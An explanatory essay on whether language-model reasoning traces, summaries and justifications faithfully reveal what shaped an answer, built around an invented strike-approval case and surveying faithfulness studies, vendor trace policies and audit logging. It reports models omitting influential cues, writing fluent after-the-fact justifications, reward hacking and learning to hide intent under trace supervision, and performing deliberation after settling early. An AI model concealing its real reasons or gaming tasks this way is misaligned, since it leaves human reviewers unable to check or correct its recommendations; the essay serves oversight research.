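# Reasoning traces, reasoning summaries and final justifications as evidence for human decision-makers

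## What texts can a human reviewer be shown?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a working text before it answers. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 can all do this. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.) An organisation may use a reasoning model to draft recommendations and leave the decision on each one to a person, such as a doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis or an officer who must approve or reject a proposed military target.

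A human reviewer can be shown one or more of three kinds of text, but cannot directly see the model's computation, which is arithmetic on very large arrays of numbers. The *raw trace* is the full working text, exactly as the model generated it. A *reasoning summary* is a shorter text made from the raw trace, usually by a second model, which the reviewer sees instead of the trace. The *final justification* is the set of reasons the model gives in its answer, or afterwards if somebody asks for them.

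Reasoning traces, reasoning summaries and final justifications are all written in ordinary prose and look like accounts of how the model arrived at its answer. People tend to treat them as the same thing. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, observe that practitioners in high-stakes settings often inspect traces to verify that a decision rests on sound reasoning, and warn that they may be trusting text that played little or no part in producing the decision. Most research on this problem uses question-answering tests and civilian volunteers, so any conclusion about military reviewers is an inference from other people doing other tasks.

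### From the question to the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from everything in its context window, the text it can draw on at that moment. At the start, the window holds only the input, which consists of the operator's instructions, the question and any accompanying documents, such as an intelligence file.

A reviewer can also be shown the raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes how Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. OpenAI says its models' traces run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, and the longest would fill dozens of printed pages.

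Developers train models to do this because it improves the answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A single pass through the model performs a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is, so a problem that needs a long and unpredictable series of steps will not fit into one pass. Once the model has written down a partial result, it can use that result in the next step, as a person doing long division uses scrap paper, and it can continue for as many steps as the problem needs.

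When the trace ends, the model writes its answer. The output format of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, separates the two. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* assigns the trace to a channel named "analysis" and the answer to one named "final". The reasons given in the answer are the most common form of final justification. The same model writes them, using the input, the trace and whatever part of the answer it has already written. If the answer opens with its conclusion, the model generates every reason after it with the conclusion already in context.

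A reviewer can also ask the model for its reasons later, in a follow-up question. Whether the model still has its earlier reasoning at that point depends on a setting that the reviewer will probably never see. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive their earlier reasoning in a new turn of the conversation. The GPT-5.6 models do, as long as the application gives them access to the earlier response, but the reasoning does not carry over if the follow-up question goes to a model from another family. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context window for most of its newer models and removes it for older ones. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini handles each request independently and has no access to its earlier thoughts unless the application sends back an encrypted record of them. Without its earlier reasoning, the model composes its reasons from the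 file and its own earlier answer, much as an outsider would have to.

The reasoning summary cannot influence the answer, because the answer draws on the trace, even when the summary arrives piece by piece while the trace is still being written. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of its developer guide, gives an example in which the question is what the capital of France is. The summary mentions a plan to be brief and perhaps add a hint of the city's history, art and culture, but the answer is one sentence naming Paris. A reader of that summary learns of an idea that does not appear in the answer, and cannot tell what else the trace contained.

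Companies differ in which of these texts they release, and some return the raw trace only in encrypted form. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in reasoning texts, counts an encrypted trace as no access. This is right for a human reviewer, who can't read the encrypted text.

### An invented case: the command post

In an invented case, an officer has to decide whether to approve a strike on a building, and asks a reasoning model whether the building is still a command post. The file holds this week's satellite images, which show an antenna on the roof and two vehicles in the yard, and an observer's note that few people go in or out. It also holds a three-week-old entry in which another officer labelled the building "command post". The model answers that the building probably still is one.

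The raw trace includes this passage:

> There's an antenna on the roof and two vehicles, and hardly anyone goes in or out. It could be a headquarters or just a repair shop. An officer labelled it "command post" three weeks ago and probably knew more than this file shows, so I'll go with it still being one. The antenna and the vehicles fit that.

The reasoning summary is shorter:

> Reviewed the recent imagery and earlier entries in the file. Considered other possible uses of the building before settling on continued use as a command post.

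The final justification, in the answer that the officer receives, is this:

> The building is probably still a command post. The roof antenna is consistent with military communications, and the vehicles in the yard indicate that personnel still use it.

Suppose also that a colleague deletes the old label and runs the model on the same file ten times. In nine runs, the model answers that the evidence does not settle the matter. With the label in place, it answers "probably still a command post" in nine runs out of ten.

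The label is a *cue*, meaning something in the input that can move the answer without being good evidence for it. Experimenters who plant cues in test questions usually call them hints. An officer's label is some evidence of what the building was three weeks ago, but very little evidence of whether it is *still* a command post. Because the cue changed the answer, the answer is an *influenced answer*. The same input can yield different answers on different occasions, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that even removing a comma can change a model's output. One run with the label and one without would therefore prove little, which is why there are ten runs.

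A text *discloses* a cue if it mentions that the cue played a part in the answer. In this case, the raw trace discloses the label. The final justification does not, although the antenna and vehicles it cites are in the file. The summary is harder to score. Its phrase "earlier entries" covers the label, but an officer who did not already know about the label would never guess that it had determined the answer, so under this definition the summary does not disclose it.

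If the text omits the old label and mentions only the antenna and the vehicles, the officer may mistake the answer for new confirmation of the label and count one piece of evidence twice. If she knew that the answer rested on the label, she could find out who entered it and on what grounds.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers who study such explanations distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), following Jacovi and Goldberg, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the reasoning of the underlying model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful.

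In the command-post case, the more faithful text is the less impressive one. The trace shows deference to an old label, which is a poor reason for a strike, while the justification contains two respectable observations that did not determine the answer. Nwadike and colleagues add a third property, *validity*, which is whether the steps in a trace are correct. A trace can faithfully report bad reasoning, which is much of why it is useful to the officer, because a bad reason she can read is grounds for rejecting the recommendation.

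Plausibility is easy to measure because researchers can ask people to rate an explanation, or compare it with one a person wrote, without knowing what the model did. The ratings depend on who gives them. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer to check whether an explanation is faithful. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) instead used consistency checks, which test whether a model's behaviour agrees with the explanation it has given. They found that the result varied with the kind of explanation, the model and the task, and concluded that such explanations should not be trusted in general. For a trace, Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step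 that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

Li and colleagues applied this kind of intervention to Qwen 3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, using synthetic requests to a music assistant, some of them harmful or hateful. They inserted flawed steps halfway through the model's traces. Performance fell in what they call the hard cases, but the model still managed the easy ones. They also measured how closely the model's internal state lined up with a direction that separates unsafe requests from safe ones. The insertions shifted that state for many steps in the hard cases, but only slightly and briefly in the easy ones, where Li and colleagues call the trace "decorative". They tested one small model on one narrow task, so the result doesn't show how common decorative traces are elsewhere, but it does show that text written before an answer need not have helped produce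 it.

### Why a fluent justification can miss the cause

There is more reason to be suspicious of a final justification, because the model writes it after the answer is settled. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the internal processes that generate its outputs. The same mechanism produces the answer and then the explanation, with no record of how it behaved the first time. So when a model has to give reasons, it generates text that fits what is already in the context window, as it does for any other request.

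In the command-post case, the context window contains the conclusion and a file that includes an antenna and two vehicles. Any competent staff writer asked to justify the same conclusion from the same file would write much the same two sentences without knowing how the model reached its view. The window also contains the trace, with its remark about the label, and the model could repeat that remark. But it doesn't need the remark to write convincing reasons, and citing another officer's old entry would make the answer look weaker.

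Training probably adds to the effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that developers optimise models for coherent and helpful responses and that models tend to agree with their users. Both tendencies make an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate. They cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. They also argue that asking a model for reasons can change its answer, in which case the reviewer reads a defence of a decision the model might not otherwise have made.

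Justifications still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which other models tried to predict a given model's behaviour, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The result was the same when the researchers supplied reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. This is good evidence that explanations carry information about a model's criteria, but it is an average over many cases. An officer has to decide about one building, and a justification could correctly convey that the model counts a roof antenna in favour of "command post" while leaving out the label that decided the model's answer for that building.

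A trace that omits a cue may still have helped produce the answer. Nwadike and colleagues report Zaman and Srivastava's argument that many faithfulness tests require a trace to mention every influential cue, and so conflate helping to cause an answer with fully explaining it. A hint that the text never mentions may still act through the trace. The old label, for instance, might lead the model to write at length about the antenna and only briefly about the lack of foot traffic. The causal argument seems right, but it does little for the officer, who would be reading a trace that really did produce the answer and still not know about the label.

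For each of the three texts, the officer's position depends on what the text discloses about the influences on the answer and on what readers do with it, including whether they notice what it discloses and whether reading it improves their decisions.

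## Which of these texts do AI companies release?

The officer in the command-post case always receives the final justification. Whether she can also read a summary or the raw trace depends on which company made the model and how the *integrator* configured her software. The integrator is a contractor or in-house team that builds an application around another company's model. The application sends each question to the model through an API (a programming interface) and shows the officer the parts of the response that the integrator selected.

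Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not return the raw traces of the models they sell through their APIs. The table lists what they return instead, according to their developer guides, and includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss for comparison.

| Model and source | Raw trace | Default when the model reasons | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic, November 2026) | No | Newer models: an empty field. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier: a summary | On request |
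| GPT (OpenAI, November 2026) | No | No summary | On request, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organisation |
| Gemini (Google, September 2026) | No | The answer only | On request, but it can be empty |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, undated) | Yes | The raw trace | The operator has to produce one |

### Claude, GPT and Gemini

Claude returned summaries by default when an application had reasoning switched on in Opus 4.6, and integrators can easily miss that this has changed. If they move the application to Opus 4.7 or a Claude 5 model without changing the display setting, the same request can succeed but return an empty summary field. Anthropic recommends the empty field for applications that do not show reasoning to their users, because the answer then starts to appear sooner. The customer pays for the full trace with either setting.

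A reviewer might try to get around the restriction by asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer, but six recent models, including Opus 5.5, may refuse. Anthropic's examples of wording that can cause a refusal include requests for the model's private notes, a running log of its reasoning, or its reasoning verbatim. Such wording may be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the integrator writes and the officer probably never sees. The model could therefore refuse an ordinary question from her because the integrator once added a line telling it to record all its reasoning. Anthropic names no fallback model for these cases and tells developers to change the prompt. The officer may still ask for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result, but she will get a final justification.

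OpenAI also provides summaries only on request. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* prints o4-mini's complete response to a request for a joke. The model used 148 tokens, 128 of them for reasoning. The response contains the joke, the token counts, an identifier for the reasoning and an empty list where a summary would go. A reader can see roughly how much the model reasoned, but not the reasoning itself.

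The summary field may be empty even when summaries are switched on. Google says this can happen with simple requests, when the model did not reason enough to produce a summary, and with some kinds of content, such as images. Claude sometimes skips reasoning on easy questions, and Anthropic withholds some passages for safety reasons, returning them only in encrypted form. An officer who sees an empty panel can't tell whether the model did no reasoning, the company withheld it, or the integrator never asked for it.

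During long tasks that use tools such as database search, several recent Claude models also write short progress notes for the person watching. When reasoning summaries are on, these notes arrive in the same form as the summaries, so the application can't tell them apart. A reviewer could easily read a note the model wrote for her as a report of its private reasoning.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its raw traces, because the model generates them on the operator's own hardware. In its guidance on gpt-oss, OpenAI asks developers who build an API for the model to return the trace with each response unless the request excludes it. It also tells them not to show the trace to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal information the operator meant to keep private, such as system prompt instructions. OpenAI intends the raw traces for analysis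 and safety research, and recommends giving users a summary from a second model that also blocks harmful content.

This advice is sensible for a public chatbot but suits the officer poorly. She is cleared to read the file, and she has good reason to know what the operator told the model, since an instruction to treat existing labels as reliable would affect whether she should believe the answer. A filter built to block harmful content may also not work well on a discussion of whether to bomb a building. An operator could reasonably treat a trained reviewer as one of the people OpenAI meant the raw trace for.

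Even with an open-weight model, the decision-maker may not see the reasoning traces. If a contractor runs the model, the contractor holds the traces, and the integrator can leave them off the screen. Traces are also easy to lose. Under OpenAI's format, the software drops earlier traces from the conversation once the model has answered and a new turn begins, so an operator who saves only the running conversation will not keep them.

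### Why companies withhold the trace

OpenAI hid the traces of o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning models it released in September 2024. By contrast, Anthropic announced in its technical report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in early 2025, that it had decided to make the model's reasoning visible to users. With Claude 4 that May, Anthropic began replacing some full traces with summaries. According to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025), the company said that the change would preserve visibility for users "while better securing our models". Anthropic said at the time that only about 5% of traces needed summarising and that most were short enough to display in full. By November 2026, customers who asked for Claude's reasoning always received a summary.

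Companies keep traces secret partly to prevent copying. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, and traces are especially useful for this because they contain the working as well as the result. OpenAI describes some of its restrictions on reusing encrypted reasoning as safeguards against distillation. Anthropic gives the same reason for rejecting requests that return encrypted reasoning with an altered conversation around it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that copying threatens national security because it lets foreign laboratories catch up despite American export controls on advanced chips, and that the danger grows if they publish the copied models. The companies also have a commercial interest in preventing copying, and OpenAI named "competitive advantage" among its reasons in 2024.

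Another reason is the risk of misuse. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned that malicious users might study the visible reasoning to find better ways to *jailbreak* the model, or get it to break its safety rules. Anthropic now says summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while preventing misuse.

Neither reason applies much to the officer. She isn't training a rival model, and a military customer has other ways to stop its staff from attacking its own software. Both are reasons to distrust customers in general, and a company could make an exception for a known customer while still addressing them.

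### Would showing the trace spoil it?

OpenAI's other argument from 2024 would apply to the officer as well, because it concerns the quality of the trace. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) quotes it at length. OpenAI wanted to monitor traces for signs of bad behaviour, such as attempts to manipulate the user. This requires the model to be free to write anything in its trace, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow company policy or to please users. An untrained trace may contain things that OpenAI would not want users to read, so it kept the trace hidden. The argument seems to assume that a company that showed its traces would come under pressure to train them to look acceptable.

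There is good evidence that such training would do harm. While training a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI had another language model read the traces and caught the model cheating on its tasks. The traces often contained explicit statements such as "Let's hack". But OpenAI reports that when developers apply strong supervision directly to the trace, a model can learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. If that happened to the model in the command-post case, its trace might stop mentioning the old label while the label still determined the answer, so the officer would be better off with an untrained trace, even a rough and embarrassing one.

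However, this evidence is about training, and a company can show a trace without training it. The link between the two is a prediction that companies will train visible traces when customers complain about them. This is plausible, but a company might also train hidden traces for its own reasons, and its customers could not tell. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic raised a related worry, which it called much more speculative, about models learning during training that others will see their thoughts.

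OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss also weakens the 2024 argument for withholding raw traces. The company released a model whose traces any operator can read and warned that they may contain harmful content, which suggests that it had not cleaned them up for an audience. It asked operators to show the public a summary instead. The 2024 argument is therefore a fair reason to keep raw traces off public screens, where they would draw the most complaints, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a professional reviewer.

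The objection to all these reasons is that customers cannot audit what they cannot read. Willison, a software developer, raised it on the day o1-preview came out. He disliked running a complex prompt while key details of its evaluation were hidden from him, and called the policy "a big step backwards". OpenAI's later research strengthens his complaint. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. OpenAI can therefore check its models with a better method than it lets its customers use.

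OpenAI's own monitoring cannot replace monitoring by the officer's colleagues. OpenAI can search traces for general kinds of misbehaviour, but nobody there knows that a three-week-old label in one customer's file deserves suspicion. The officer's colleagues might know. It is unclear how much the trace would help them, since Anthropic said in 2025, when discussing its own visible traces, that models very often act on factors they do not mention.

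### Full traces by contract

Some customers could at one time ask for full reasoning traces instead of summaries. When Anthropic introduced summaries in May 2025, it invited users who needed raw traces for advanced prompt engineering (writing better instructions for a model) to contact its sales team about a "Developer Mode" with full access. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud company that resells Claude, described a similar route in *Extended thinking*, a January 2026 draft guide for its European Sovereign Cloud. AWS told customers to contact their account team for the full reasoning of Claude 4 models, and said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full trace to everyone.

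Both offers concern the Claude 4 generation, so a customer may not get the same terms for a Claude 5 model. The offers also do not show what Anthropic charged, what conditions it set or whether any defence customer accepted. OpenAI and Google mention no exceptions to their rules. A ministry that wants its reviewers to read raw traces from a commercial model would have to negotiate for them, preferably before signing a contract, because the standard API does not supply them.

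### What stays in the log

Suppose the strike goes ahead, and six months later an inquiry asks why the model called the building a command post. If the integrator left Claude's default in place, the log contains the question, the answer and a *signature*, a string of characters that holds an encrypted copy of the full trace. Anthropic's servers can decrypt it, but the inquiry cannot, and Anthropic tells developers not to try to interpret it.

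The inquiry could not count on the model to reproduce the trace either. A request for the verbatim reasoning may be refused, and Claude's recent models can use encrypted reasoning from only some other models. For four of these recent models, the encrypted blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked account. If investigators load the log into a new account or switch to a later model, the API may discard the block without returning an error.

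When a customer does not allow OpenAI to store its data, as a defence ministry might not, the API returns the reasoning in encrypted form. When the customer sends it back, OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it without writing anything to disk. The customer then has the only lasting copy but can't read it.

An archive full of such blocks may look complete, and an auditor who checks only that each decision has a reasoning entry would pass it. The integrator has to switch summaries on before the system goes into use, because the display setting applies to each request when the application sends it. Switching them on after an incident produces summaries only of new runs, which may not reach the same answer.

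A usable log would hold the text of the summary, the final answer, the whole input file, the exact model version, the display setting and the date. With an open-weight model, it would also hold the raw trace in plain text. The date matters because AWS warns that the instructions given to the summarising model may change, so two summaries written months apart may differ even if the reasoning is the same. The input file is the most important item, because the inquiry can delete the label from it and run the model again.

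## Does the raw trace disclose what changed the answer?

In the command-post case, the old label appears in the raw trace as the reason for the answer. Real traces are less dependable. A model can follow a label without any working, and models often leave such simple cues out of the trace. Measured average disclosure rates range from 25% to almost 99%, depending on the model, the cues and the method of judging. When a model has to work something out before it can use a cue, the working nearly always reveals the cue.

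### The paired-question test

The best-known measurement is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. They put each question to the model twice, once as it stood and once with a cue that pointed to one of the options. Some of the cues pointed to the right option and others to a wrong one. If the cue pointed to option A, it took one of six forms:

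- an opinion, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A
- an earlier reply in the conversation, in which the model appears to have chosen A already
- a small mark that sits beside the correct option in a series of worked examples, and beside A in the real question
- metadata around the question that includes A as the answer
- a piece of grading code that shows that the grader will accept A
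- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, that the answer is A, and that the model may decide whether to use this

The researchers counted an answer as influenced if the model chose the cued option with the cue and a different option without it. For influenced answers only, a language model then read the trace and judged whether it disclosed the cue.

Among answers that changed to the cued option, the raw score is the fraction whose traces disclose the cue. This score needs a correction because a model sometimes changes its answer when it sees the same question again. Some of those changes are to the cued option by chance, so the trace has no influence to disclose. Chen and colleagues estimated the number of these chance changes from the answers that changed to an uncued option.

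Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and never chooses the cued option when the cue is absent. With the cue present, 40 answers move to the cued option, 10 move to the other two options, and 50 stay the same. The cue cannot explain the 10, so they are chance changes, an average of 5 per option. If chance changes are spread evenly, about 5 of the 40 moves to the cued option were also due to chance, which leaves 35 caused by the cue. Now suppose the judge finds that 14 traces disclose the cue. The raw score is 14 out of 40, or 35%, and the corrected score is 14 out of 35, or 40%.

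In general, let *p* be the share of answers that move to the cued option, *q* the share that move to any other option, and *n* the number of options. The fraction of apparent influence that is genuine is

α = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) × *p*)

and the corrected score is the raw score divided by α, with a ceiling of 100%. In the example, α is 1 − 0.10 / (2 × 0.40), or 0.875.

The assumption that chance changes are spread evenly across the options is weakest when the cue points to the correct answer. A model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt without any help, so chance changes will favour the correct option. The score will then penalise the trace for omitting a cue that had no effect.

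### What Chen and colleagues found

According to Anthropic's account of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue in 25% of influenced answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, on average across the six kinds of cue. For the class of prompts that includes the unauthorised-access message, Anthropic gives 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports 20% for Claude and 29% for R1 on potentially harmful prompts, probably because it groups the cues differently. In both sets of figures, most traces did not disclose that the model had used an answer it should not have had.

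Traces that left out the cue were longer than those that disclosed it, averaging 2,064 tokens against 1,439 for Claude, as The Decoder reports. A reviewer who takes length as a sign of care could therefore be misled. One possible reason for the difference is that arguing for an option takes more words than citing a professor. Disclosure also tended to be lower on harder questions, where a reviewer has most reason to want help from the trace.

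Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived, that real tasks differ from multiple-choice quizzes and have higher stakes, and that the questions were not hard enough to force the models to use their traces. Both models date from early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

### Twelve open-weight models in 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. He used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and six similar kinds of cue, all pointing to a wrong option. The models changed their answers to match a cue 10,276 times, excluding the visual cue, which rarely worked. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the models disclosed the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and gpt-oss-120B reached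 84.9%. Model size hardly predicted the disclosure rate.

The kind of cue made a large difference to how often traces disclosed it. In the table, the strict judge is Claude Sonnet 4, which looked for signs that the answer depended on the cue. The looser method searched the trace for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| Cue | What the input contained | Strict judge | Looser method |
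|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | A statement that the model chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert opinion | A statement that a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question that give an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | A statement that the automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | A statement that someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

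The officer's label is most like the two cues at the top, because it is somebody's earlier judgement that the model can adopt out of deference or for consistency. Those two cues have the lowest disclosure rates under the strict judge, which found disclosure in about half of the 2,684 answers they influenced. Models disclosed cues that amount to cheating more often, perhaps because those cues are odd enough to remark on, which a label in an intelligence file is not.

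A high disclosure rate does not make a model safer if cues sway it more often. Young gave every model the same questions and cues. Cues influenced 1,308 of Qwen3.5-27B's answers, and at a disclosure rate of 68.3%, about 415 of those came without disclosure. Seed-1.6-Flash had a disclosure rate of 39.7%, but cues influenced only 612 of its answers, about 369 of them without disclosure. An officer using either model would have received answers swayed by an undisclosed cue about equally often.

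For DeepSeek-R1, Young measured 74.8%, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues had reported. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that his judge used a broader definition of disclosure. The difference may also be partly because Chen and colleagues used some correct cues, which traces may mention less often. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that holds more widely, tests that use only wrong cues will overstate how often a trace would mention a correct old label.

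### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

The measured disclosure rate can depend as much on the choice of judge as on the choice of model. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers. A search for telltale phrases found disclosure in 74.4% of them, the same search followed by the panel of models found it in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 69.7%. The gap was far wider for some models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models with the panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%.

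The methods disagreed most about expert opinions. The panel method found disclosure in 883 traces where Claude did not, and the reverse happened twice. In Young's example of the pattern behind this, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis of the chemistry, it also arrives at B. A phrase search counts this as disclosure because the trace mentions the professor, but Claude doesn't, because the trace presents the professor's view as incidental to the model's own analysis.

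Young considers both readings defensible, and he had no human labels to decide between them. The stricter reading seems better for informing a reviewer. Every answer in his data had moved to the cued option when the cue appeared, so a claim to have reached that option independently is probably false. The exceptions are answers that changed by chance, which he did not correct for. If a trace included the old label and then a claim that the antenna and vehicles independently pointed to a command post, the officer would know that the model had seen the label, but she might still count the same evidence twice.

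A bare mention is still somewhat useful because it lets her see which item to ask about. If the aim is only to raise suspicion, the looser figures are the relevant ones. They are fairly encouraging for expert opinions and much less so for earlier answers.

Researchers also disagree about which answers to include. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* examines the cases in which the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue, which made up 67% to 76% of the total. Earlier work had treated these cases as automatically faithful, but many models failed to mention the cue in them too. Objecting to this is reasonable if the purpose is to learn everything the model took into account, but an officer who wants to know what changed an answer loses little when a trace omits a cue that changed nothing.

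She cannot tell from any of these rates whether the particular trace in front of her is complete. Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning, so in *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge whether more than 1,000 traces from four models were faithful, using visible signs such as skipped steps. Among the traces for correct answers, the experts judged 185 unfaithful and 605 faithful. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasons given for it are the real ones.

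### Cues that take working to use

The main reply to Chen and colleagues came in August 2025 from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its researchers gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, and tested whether an automated monitor could tell from the trace that a model was using a clue. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed its trace to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell.

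Whether the trace discloses a cue depends on what the model has to do to use it. "The professor thinks it's A" requires no working, so a model can follow it and fill the trace with something else. But if a clue gives the answer in a code that takes several steps to decode, a model that cannot do all the steps in a single pass has to write some of them down, and a reader can then see where the answer came from.

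METR's standard is easier to meet than the one Chen and colleagues used. A trace can contain enough information for a monitor to detect a clue without stating that the clue decided the answer. The monitor was also a machine looking only for the clue, so METR's result doesn't show whether a person reading under pressure would notice it. Still, the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Anthropic itself suggested that a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning on harder tasks.

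The evidence favours Chen and colleagues on simple cues, although their figures of 25% and 39% look too low for the open-weight models of 2026. It favours METR on cues that take several written steps to use. A hard question does not by itself put a case in the second group, because models may be most likely to use a simple cue when the question is hard.

In a military file, another officer's old label is a simple cue. Comparing vehicle counts across a month of images and matching them to a unit's rotation takes several steps and is closer to a complex cue, and an error in it would probably be visible in the trace. The trace is therefore better evidence of how the model analyzed the imagery than of whether it deferred to the other officer.

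### When does a trace leave nothing out?

Tests with planted cues can find only the influences that somebody thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general definition based on the input *P*, the trace *C* and the answer *A*. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the input bears on the answer reaches the answer by way of the trace. In a shortcut, it reaches the answer directly. Their definition has three conditions:

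- **Sufficiency.** Someone who knows the trace can predict the answer. Formally, the entropy H(*A* | *C*), which measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, is low.
- **Completeness.** Once the trace is known, the input adds almost nothing to predicting the answer. Formally, the conditional mutual information I(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero.
- **Necessity.** Changing the trace changes the answer.

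An undisclosed label can break the completeness condition. Suppose a model has processed many similar files, half with an old label and half without. All the traces read alike, discussing the antenna and the vehicles but stopping short of a conclusion. The model answers "probably still a command post" nine times out of ten with the label and once in ten without it. A person who sees only a trace can do no better than guess the answer, so her uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If she also sees the file, she can look for the label and predict the answer correctly nine times out of ten, which reduces her uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. The traces are incomplete because the file adds about 0.53 bits of information about the answer that they did not contain.

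This definition doesn't require anybody to guess the cue in advance, but it has a weakness as a guide for reviewers. If every trace ended with "so it's still a command post" or "so it's unclear", the reader could predict the answer from the last line. The file would add nothing to that prediction, so the traces would count as complete even if they never mentioned the label. Completeness in this sense measures only how well the trace predicts the answer, and a reviewer also needs the reasons.

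Jia and colleagues turned the conditions into measurements that need access to a model's internal workings, for example by tracing how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text. They tested these measurements on two small models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four larger language models, acting as judges, found that Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. With only two models to rank, this was a modest test. Most of the new measurements matched the judges' order, but one measure of necessity reversed it.

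### Answers that settle early

A model can also settle on an answer early in the trace and keep writing as if it were undecided. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer at each point in the trace. They also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. They then gave the unfinished trace to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the text already indicated a final answer.

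On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before the language model reading the trace could. On GPQA questions, which take several steps, all three methods started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader gained accuracy over the trace, where zero means equal rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions, the probe could detect some of that model's answers before they were evident in the trace.

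Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Some of the hesitation in the traces was genuine, however. Passages of backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift. A reader can therefore give some weight to a visible change of mind, but less to a long, steady build-up towards a conclusion.

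Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same kind of early commitment in decisions about whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. In some cases a probe could read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then altered the model's internal state along the direction that encoded the decision, which reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the trace often gave reasons for the new one, so a reader would have seen an orderly argument for a choice that the experimenters had caused.

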